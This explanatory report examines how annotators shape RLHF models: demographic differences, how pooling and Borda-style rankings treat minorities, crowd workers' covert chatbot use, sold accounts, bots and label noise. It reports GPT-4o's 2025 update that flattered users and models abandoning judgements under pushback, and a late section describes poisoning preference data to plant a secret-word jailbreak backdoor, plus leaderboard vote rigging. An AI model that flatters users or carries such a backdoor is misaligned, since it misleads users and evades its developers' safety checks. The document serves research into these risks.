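A real difference between group averages can be almost useless for predicting what one person will choose. In POPQUORN, Black participants rated comments 0.29 points more offensive on average than White participants did. If each group's ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes its members.

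*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much information about group membership improves a model that already learns from each annotator individually. It used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. One model learned a separate pattern for each annotator. Another also learned a pattern for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group, and a control version assigned people to groups at random. The model with real groups did not perform significantly better than either of the others. For men's labels, for instance, the accuracy score was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

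That test made it hard to show that demographics improve predictions, because the model had already learned from an average of about 17 labels by each person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tried predicting the labels of people who were not in the training data. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, with 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people in total. They trained a language model to predict each label from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the annotator, or both.

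For annotators the model had seen before, demographic traits improved the predictions somewhat, and an annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new annotators, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The traits had helped with familiar annotators mainly when a person's combination of traits was unique and so identified that person.

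These results are compatible with POPQUORN, because a shift of 0.2 points in a group's average will rarely change which of five ratings is the best guess for one member. A model can therefore fail to predict individuals' ratings even when the groups differ. Group differences can be larger when the text concerns the annotator's own group. The 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues cites research in which LGBTQ annotators found homophobic comments more toxic than other annotators did. A representative sample can therefore correct some averages, but a developer who knows an annotator's age and race still knows little about what that person will prefer.

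None of these tasks asked people to compare two chatbot responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed such comparisons in Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice. Annotators disagreed most about layout, differing about twice as much on it as on the next most divisive feature. Most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

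### What pooling does to a minority

Standard RLHF combines such choices without regard to who made them. Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A nine times in ten, the other 30% choose B nine times in ten, and everyone makes the same number of comparisons. A then wins

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

or 66% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model puts A ahead by ln(0.66 / 0.34), which is also about 0.66. If the language model starts out equally likely to write either response and beta is 0.1, training to the optimum makes the odds about 760 to 1. The model writes A 99.9% of the time.

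| Share of annotators who favour A | A's share of comparisons | A's lead in score | How often the model writes A, beta 1 | How often the model writes A, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 96% |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 54% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 46% | −0.16 | 46% | 17% |

If 45% of the annotators favour A, the model writes B about 83% of the time. So if the developer recruits a crowd in which 45% favour A instead of 55%, the answer most users see changes from A to B. The share of women on Prolific changed by at least ten percentage points after the viral video of 2021, although this would affect a model only where men and women wanted different answers.

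The pooled score matches neither group's preferences. A reward model trained only on the larger group would put A 2.2 points ahead, and one trained only on the smaller group would put B 2.2 points ahead. The same 66% could also come from a crowd in which each person chooses A two times in three. Users who resembled that crowd would lose little by always getting A. If users were divided like the two groups and always got A, three in ten would almost never get the response they prefer.

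Real training is less extreme, because it stops before reaching the optimum and because a prompt often gives clues about what the user wants. Someone who asks for a list will probably get one. The problem remains where the prompt gives no clue, as when two people ask the same question about a contested subject in the same words.

### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out mathematically what a reward model learns in such cases. They call anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity, a passing mood or the criterion the annotator was applying.

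A reward model trained on many annotators' comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear.

The rule can rank a response first even when most people prefer another. Suppose 55% of annotators like A best, then B, then C, while 45% like B best, then C, then A.

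| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. This isn't obviously a bad outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 45% of annotators rank A last. But if the developer had never generated C, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of responses to show annotators can therefore change the winner even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

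Annotators could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs the information. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain twenty units. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 units, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons.

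No method can always recover average usefulness from such comparisons, however many there are. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model does rank responses by average usefulness if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response. The ranking can be wrong when one response divides people much more than another, as the grant information does.

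Their experiment with Anthropic's early data shows that instructions can act as hidden context too. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. A developer who merges data collected under different instructions gets a compromise that neither set of instructions called for.

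### How far RLHF can fall short on average

The grant example raises the question of how large the loss can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured it with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average usefulness / average usefulness achieved

A distortion of 2 means that users could have been served twice as well on average. The researchers calculated the worst case over all possible populations, so their figures do not estimate the distortion of any actual model.

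They assigned each response a usefulness between 0 and 1 for each user, and assumed that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with k times the difference in usefulness in place of the difference in scores. The number k measures how reliably people choose the response that is more useful to them. (The paper calls it beta, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of that name.) When k is 5, someone who finds one response perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time.

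If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 1.1 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10. An example shows why. Suppose a fifth of users find response A perfect and all the others worthless, while four fifths find A worthless and each of the others slightly useful, at 0.1. With k at 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the few who love it choose it nearly every time and the many who dislike it choose against it only 62% of the time. The other responses also tie with one another. The data therefore show a tie all round, although A has an average usefulness of 0.2 and each of the others only 0.08. With many responses to choose from, a developer could find A only by luck.

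Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle reveal who feels strongly, but RLHF ignores who made each choice, so the limit still applies to it. RLHF can also do worse than the limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst case is higher than the figure above but no higher than that figure squared, which is 6.4 when k is 5.

With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with k. Suppose 97% of users value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With k at 5, B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B slightly above A. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write C. If the starting model almost never writes C, however, the penalty can prevent it from moving there, and training then favours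 B over A. Average usefulness is then 0.03, instead of the 0.19 that A would have given.

This example requires an unusual setup in which annotators mostly judge a response that the model hardly ever produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, showed that this setup is essential. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, the worst-case distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to k times the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to write. When the two match, RLHF does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. The reply is more a refinement than a rebuttal, since Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

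Developers usually collect comparisons on responses from the current model or a closely related one, which keeps the mismatch small. The mismatch is likely to be larger when they reuse an old dataset or one collected for another model.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* states the result more strongly, saying that a matched RLHF model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. In the technical result, the worst case still grows with k even when the match is perfect. RLHF is close to the best anyone can do with anonymous comparisons, but that may be well short of what they could do if they knew how much each user cared.

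A model that is highly useful on average can also serve some people badly. If everyone in the 70–30 example cares equally, always writing A maximises the average but gives 30% of users the wrong response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) calculated the loss for separate groups, using one comparison per person simulated from real ratings of four coffees. It tested Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that looks for a mix of responses no other mix would beat. Gölz and colleagues had shown that this method reaches the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole. But the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.08 under a method that could serve each group differently.

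### Traces of annotators in preference data

The ideal test of whether annotators have influenced a model would be to train it twice on the same prompts and responses, changing only who chose between the responses. Most of the available evidence is less direct and could partly reflect other influences, because a model also picks up opinions and phrasing from the text it first learned to predict, from example answers, and from the developer's instructions to annotators.

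Movva and colleagues looked for preferences in seven public datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer. For each dataset, they trained a small network to reduce the differences between responses to 32 recurring features, such as the use of slang, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then measured how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. These features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict.

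Some traits that helped a response in one dataset hurt it in another. Jokes and an informal tone helped on Arena and Reddit, but jokes hurt in Anthropic's early data and informality hurt in PRISM. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect there. Most of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

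These contrasts reflect how the preferences were collected as well as people's values. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so the person judging a refusal is often the one who wanted the harmful answer. For half of its data, Anthropic had asked its workers to pick the less harmful response. The responses being compared also differed. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request, but a reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

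One of the paper's experiments isolates the effect of the votes. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested how often it picked the safe answer from a set of options. It did so 8.9% of the time, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons in which refusal played the largest part and trained the model again from the same starting point. The success rate rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the test's other subjects. Since only the votes had changed, the difference cannot be explained by the responses or the text used to train the starting model. But the researchers reversed the votes themselves instead of recruiting a different crowd, and they did not then train a chatbot.

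### Traces in finished models

Researchers can use opinion surveys to look for annotators' views in a trained model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues gave language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs questions from Pew's surveys of Americans and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and higher-income people.

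Santurkar and colleagues noted a resemblance to the annotators in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. Comparing models before and after human feedback helps separate the effects of later training from those of the original text, but it cannot separate the annotators' views from the rest of that training, which also drew on example answers and OpenAI's instructions. The resemblance is weak evidence because only 19 annotators answered the survey and its published results do not cover politics or income. The models are also several generations old.

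Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, later tested seven open reward models directly and found a different pattern. The study gave them questions from the same source and converted their scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions. These distributions were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and furthest from those of Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

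The method of comparison could produce that consistency even if the models had not picked up the same bias from their annotators. If a reward model gives "yes" and "no" almost equal scores, it will look closer to a group that divides 55 to 45 than to one that divides 90 to 10, even though its scores don't reflect an opinion. Groups with strong shared views would then rank low in every model. Elle did not compare the reward models with versions trained on other people's choices, or with the language models that developers built them from, so the results do not show where the opinions came from.

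Annotators' influence may be easier to trace in a model's vocabulary than in its opinions. Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and a popular explanation was that annotators in African countries, where formal English uses "delve" more often, had rewarded it. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* found no evidence that the training text or the design of the models was responsible. Tests of models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but participants in an online study seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words.

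In a 2025 follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward identified words that Meta's Llama used more after training on human feedback. They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. People systematically preferred the versions with them. Because participants judged finished texts, the experiment isolates their taste for these words from the effects of model training. It does not show that Meta's annotators had the same taste or that nationality affected it. Llama's later training also included example answers, which could have introduced some of the words.

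The clearest case in a widely used product involves ratings from users rather than hired annotators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

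The update started from an existing model, so the original training text is an unlikely cause of the sudden change. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how it used newer data and users' stored memories, and it published no test that added the ratings alone. It also did not report who had given the ratings. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it partly because of that trial, so users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release it.

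## False workers, AI-written answers and manipulation

A recorded preference does not always come from the person named on the account. Some annotators save effort by letting a chatbot do the judging, which adds the chatbot's preferences to the data. Others work under a false name, country or qualification, sometimes through a bought account, to get a job they could not otherwise have. They may judge carefully, but the records of who did the judging are then false. A few annotators may choose badly on purpose to change what the model learns, and they can put errors where they do the most damage.

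### Annotators who use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the best-known estimate of chatbot use by crowd workers. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and analysed 46 summaries by 44 people. They trained a classifier to detect AI writing, using summaries people had written for an older study and 320 written by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on test examples. It rated 21 of the workers' summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely.

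The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because workers often pasted phrases from the original abstract. With only 46 summaries, the margin of error for the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result may not apply to other work.

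Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and again found that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 people. Estimated AI use was 28% with no restrictions and 16% when the instructions told people not to use AI and the page also made copying difficult. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 participants whose work showed strong signs of AI use admitted it.

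By 2025 Prolific and MTurk had diverged. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones and privacy to people with approval ratings above 98%. They found signs of at least one AI-written answer from 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. Twenty of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person using several accounts. The researchers found no signs of AI use in a separate Prolific group that they had asked not to use it.

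*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, based on keystrokes from 928 people.

| Platform and date | Task | Evidence used | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, June 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | Text classifier | 33–35% |
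| Prolific, May–July 2025 | Open-ended questions in three studies | Pasting, or too few keystrokes | About 9% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey about drones | Pasting and other browser records | 8% |
| MTurk, July–August 2025 | Survey about drones | Pasting and other browser records | 84% |

The fall on Prolific doesn't prove that people there had become more honest, since the tasks and methods changed too. Looser measures give higher figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants showed copying or pasting behaviour that could indicate AI use, though people also copy and paste for other reasons. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which roughly two-thirds said they had never used AI to help with open-ended questions.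 In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues report that 44% of the researchers they surveyed had seen AI use in their own crowdsourced data.

All these studies used writing tasks, and none measured AI use in preference comparisons. AI use is harder to detect in comparisons because a click leaves no text to analyse. Workers may be just as tempted to use a chatbot for them, since it can compare two long responses in seconds.

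### What vendors do about it

Vendors forbid workers from using AI and dismiss people who do. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) describes contractors who work on OpenAI's models through companies such as Mercor. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. A few interviews cannot show what share of the work was affected.

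Other contractors do much of the checking by eye. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI-detection software, which is unreliable. Signs of AI use include repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers should not explain their suspicions, because this would help people hide AI use. The precaution makes sense, but it means that honest workers who are suspected because they work fast have nothing specific to contest.

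Prolific offers buyers an automated check instead, and says it wrongly flagged 0.6% of human answers in the company's own tests. Even a rate this low can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. If 2% of 10,000 answers were AI-written and the check caught 90% of those, it would correctly flag 180 answers and wrongly flag 59, so about a quarter of the flagged answers would have been written by humans.

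Nvidia banned annotators from using language models when it built HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web and had to explain each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair, and Nvidia kept the three judgements that agreed most closely.

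That filter removes isolated errors and some sincere minority views. It would not remove AI answers if several annotators used the same chatbot, because their judgements would tend to match. If 30% of annotators broke the rule, they would form a majority on about 16% of the pairs judged by five people. Reviewers can examine the written explanations, though a chatbot can write those too.

### How a chatbot's taste returns to training

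Developers who use AI feedback openly choose the judging model and write its instructions. When an annotator secretly uses a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which model made the choice or what the annotator asked it. The developer also pays for human judgement, and may use the chatbot's choices as human data to check whether AI feedback matches what people want.

Chatbots have preferences of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it. Suppose people choose a plain response over a chatbot-style one 55% of the time, while the chatbot picks the chatbot-style response 80% of the time. If the chatbot secretly makes 30% of the choices, the chatbot-style response wins

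0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.555

or 55.5% of comparisons. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either, training to the optimum would produce the chatbot-style response 90% of the time, compared with 12% if people had made all the choices. Annotators may then use the new model to judge the next round, which would strengthen the effect.

Collecting more data will not correct a bias that AI-written answers share, and ordinary quality checks may even reward it. In the 2023 Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, the AI-written summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the important keywords. A reviewer looking for accurate, consistent work might well have preferred them.

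A chatbot may agree with an opinion the annotator already holds and supply reasons for it. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between two responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. A written explanation that looks like independent support for the annotator's choice may therefore be the chatbot agreeing with the annotator's hint.

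### Sold accounts and hidden locations

Other people do the work themselves but not under their own names. Vendors pay different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Canada or Spain can be worth far more than one registered in India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some people buy an account, while others work on someone else's and share the earnings.

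Reporters for AlgorithmWatch posed as the owner of an Outlier account and offered 40% of its earnings to whoever did the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One claimed skills in mathematics and chemistry and said the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. Another said they managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts. The reporters also paid $100 for an account that the seller never handed over. Some of the trade is therefore fraud against would-be workers, and the advertisements overstate how many working accounts exist.

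Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI-training accounts, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether the people who register are the ones who do the work, the company did not answer directly. It said everyone must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary.

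People have reasons to use someone else's account other than deceiving a developer. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024, leaving experienced annotators without legal access to the same kind of work. Families sometimes share an account, and undocumented migrants borrow accounts for delivery work. A chemist in Nairobi working on a Canadian account may give better answers than the account's owner would.

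The false record still matters. A developer that buys 500 Spanish annotators to learn what people in Spain prefer may get the preferences of people in Kenya, and weighting the answers by recorded country would give those people more influence as "Spaniards". False accounts also distort the effective number of annotators. If 100 accounts do equal amounts of work, the pool appears to amount to 100 people. If one person operates 40 of them, the true figure is

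1 / (0.40² + 60 × 0.01²) = 6.0

A family sharing one account has the opposite effect, because several people then look like one.

### Spam on Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed account of fraud at a large vendor concerns Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Inc. magazine reported it in 2025 using internal documents, and Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The programme, Bulba Experts, was meant to use specialists. According to the documents, contributors filled it with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT.

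Former contractors said nobody checked whether people had the degrees that clients required, and that many spammers got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. One former manager said the team assigning the work once sent them 800 spammers. Some of the spammers Scale removed came back by hiding their location.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes honest annotators as well as dishonest ones, and gives people in those countries another reason to buy a foreign account. Scale also advised supervisors to check entries with an AI detector, a kind of tool described as unreliable in the 2026 instructions for OpenAI's contractors.

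A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was "filled with so many inaccuracies" and that the documents showed clear safeguards for removing spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can receive a lot of spam and remove most of it. Neither shows how much spam reached Google's training data or whether it affected a model.

### Automated respondents

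Someone with several accounts can earn more by having software do the tasks. Simple programs that fill in surveys have existed for decades, but newer AI agents can read a page, answer its questions and click through to the end.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a large comparison, found that 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk appeared to be automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform. These respondents' answers were poor and inconsistent. According to Retraction Watch, AI agents that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, which suggests that the suspicious respondents were mostly older kinds of programs rather than AI agents.

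Prolific funded that study and built the detector it tested. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But the political scientist Sean Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the findings because Prolific had not shared the tool. The trial also covered only five known agents, so it does not show how many unfamiliar ones the detector would miss.

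*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports less reassuring results. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The difference from earlier findings may come from the choice of platforms or tests. For example, someone who copies a chatbot's answers might fail a test that examines the answers but pass one that checks whether a program is operating the browser.

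Cost may not limit automation for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. The cost per survey ranged from the price of electricity to $1.81, while human participants earned £0.75. Every agent failed at least one detection check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people best, but they are little help when the task is only to click on the better response.

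Prolific occasionally requires participants to confirm their identity with a live video selfie. They get no warning and have one hour to respond. This makes it harder for one person to run many accounts, but it disadvantages people who cannot check their phones at work.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by reversing a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's public training data. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and measured the average gap between each model's scores for preferred and rejected responses on test data with no reversed labels. Reversing 16.3% of the training labels halved the gap in the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the larger one.

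The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the preferred response a higher score. On this test, the smaller model seemed almost unharmed until the damage was severe.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Random reversals, like random clicks, narrow the gap between two responses but usually don't change which one is ahead, so they barely affect measured accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its choice on 11% of test pairs but lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, so nearly half of those changes must have been from wrong to right.

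A random click matches the annotator's real preference half the time, so reversing 16.3% of labels does about as much damage as clicking at random on a third of all comparisons.

Wu also used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The selection helped less as Wu reversed more labels. With half reversed, it was no better than picking at random, although the corrupted model gave its own picks ever higher scores. The corrupted models also relied more on length, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

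The effect also depended on which comparisons were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed both models' ability to distinguish good responses from bad, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu attributes the result to close calls supplying a disproportionate share of what the model learns. A single mistaken click pushes the scores harder on an easy comparison, but many other pairs probably reflect the same preference, such as for a polite answer over an insult, and can correct the error. A close call often depends on a finer distinction that few other labels can correct.

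People are also most likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and reviewers find those mistakes hardest to prove. Tests that spread random errors evenly over a dataset may therefore understate the damage real errors do. However, the larger model tolerated more errors than the smaller one, and commercial reward models are usually larger still. Wu also did not train a chatbot with the corrupted models.

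Accidental corruption has gone unnoticed for months after a dataset's release. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset with AI-written ratings. People found the bug only through manual inspection, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Deliberate poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts chosen false labels so that a model learns something specific. In laboratory tests, this has needed far less data than reversing labels at random.

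In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr trained models to drop their safety rules whenever a prompt contained a secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Corrupting the finished chatbot required poisoning about 5%. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues made models mention a chosen company or person favourably or unfavourably by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original data.

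How much of the data an attacker must poison can depend on the training method. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to corrupt a model trained this way, compared with at least 4% for standard RLHF.

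These shares are much smaller than those in Wu's experiment because poisoned labels all train the model toward the same behavior, while random errors about cooking, law and poetry partly cancel out. If a few hundred false labels concern one rare phrase, there may be no correct labels to contradict them, and the model will still pass ordinary tests because they never use the phrase.

A single annotator could in principle supply that much. The 20 or so people who did most of the work on Anthropic's early data supplied an average of about 4% of it each. They also wrote their own prompts, which gave them more control than annotators who only judge pairs sent by a developer.

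Giving each pair of answers to several randomly chosen people partly protects against collusion. Suppose 5% of annotators collude and three people judge each pair. If all the honest annotators agree, the colluders can reverse the majority only when they make up at least two of the three judges, which happens on 0.7% of pairs. On a pair that divides honest people evenly, a single colluder raises the chance of the group's preferred result from 50% to 75%. Repeated judgements therefore protect questions with clear answers much better than contested ones. A developer can also limit how much of the data comes from one person and compare new labels with a smaller set from trusted annotators.

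### Rigged votes and malicious ratings

Voting on a public leaderboard is easier than getting onto a vendor's project. Arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports identifying which model had written a response more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds could be enough when the attacker also used votes on other models to help the favoured one. Arena had by then collected about 1.7 million votes.

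A small share of bad votes, even if they are careless rather than malicious, can change a model's rank because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated that if 10% of votes were careless or hostile, a model could move by up to five places. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences such as limiting how fast people can vote, blocking automated visitors and looking for unusual voting patterns. These defences make an attack harder but not impossible.

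Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry a similar risk if a company trains on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) showed that one user's prompts and ratings could affect everyone else who used a model, by teaching it false facts or making it write less secure code. The researchers tested models they had trained themselves, not a commercial chatbot. Developers can reduce the risk by not training on ratings of text that the user dictated and by limiting each user's influence, though limiting influence is hard when a product collects ratings without requiring an account.

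### Annotators who exaggerate

An annotator who doesn't want to harm a model may still exaggerate to gain influence. Suppose ten people rate how formal a chatbot should be from 0 to 10. If nine say 4 and the tenth honestly says 6, the average is 4.2. If the tenth says 10 instead, the average rises to 4.6, closer to the 6 they want. The median is 4 in both cases.

A single comparison leaves less room for exaggeration because it records only which response won. But someone who prefers short answers six times in ten can gain influence by choosing them every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one such person can substantially distort the result of standard RLHF. They propose a cautious method that uses a median instead of an average, which largely removes the incentive to exaggerate but involves a tradeoff in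 how well the model serves people. They also proved that any method that removes the incentive completely must, in the worst case, produce a model that serves people much less well than the best possible one.

It is not clear how often annotators misreport their preferences to influence a model. An annotator would need to care about the finished model, know roughly what others prefer and believe that their own choices make a difference. Most have little reason to believe that, since vendors often don't tell them which model they are training. Visitors to a public leaderboard, or people invited to give their community's views, may have more reason to exaggerate.

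### Sabotage outside the laboratory

Deliberate sabotage does occur. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or purposely picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. If hundreds of people judged the same pair, one false vote would change the result by less than a percentage point. But if the developer collected only one judgement per pair, as OpenAI usually did for InstructGPT, there would be no other judgements of that pair to outweigh a false one.

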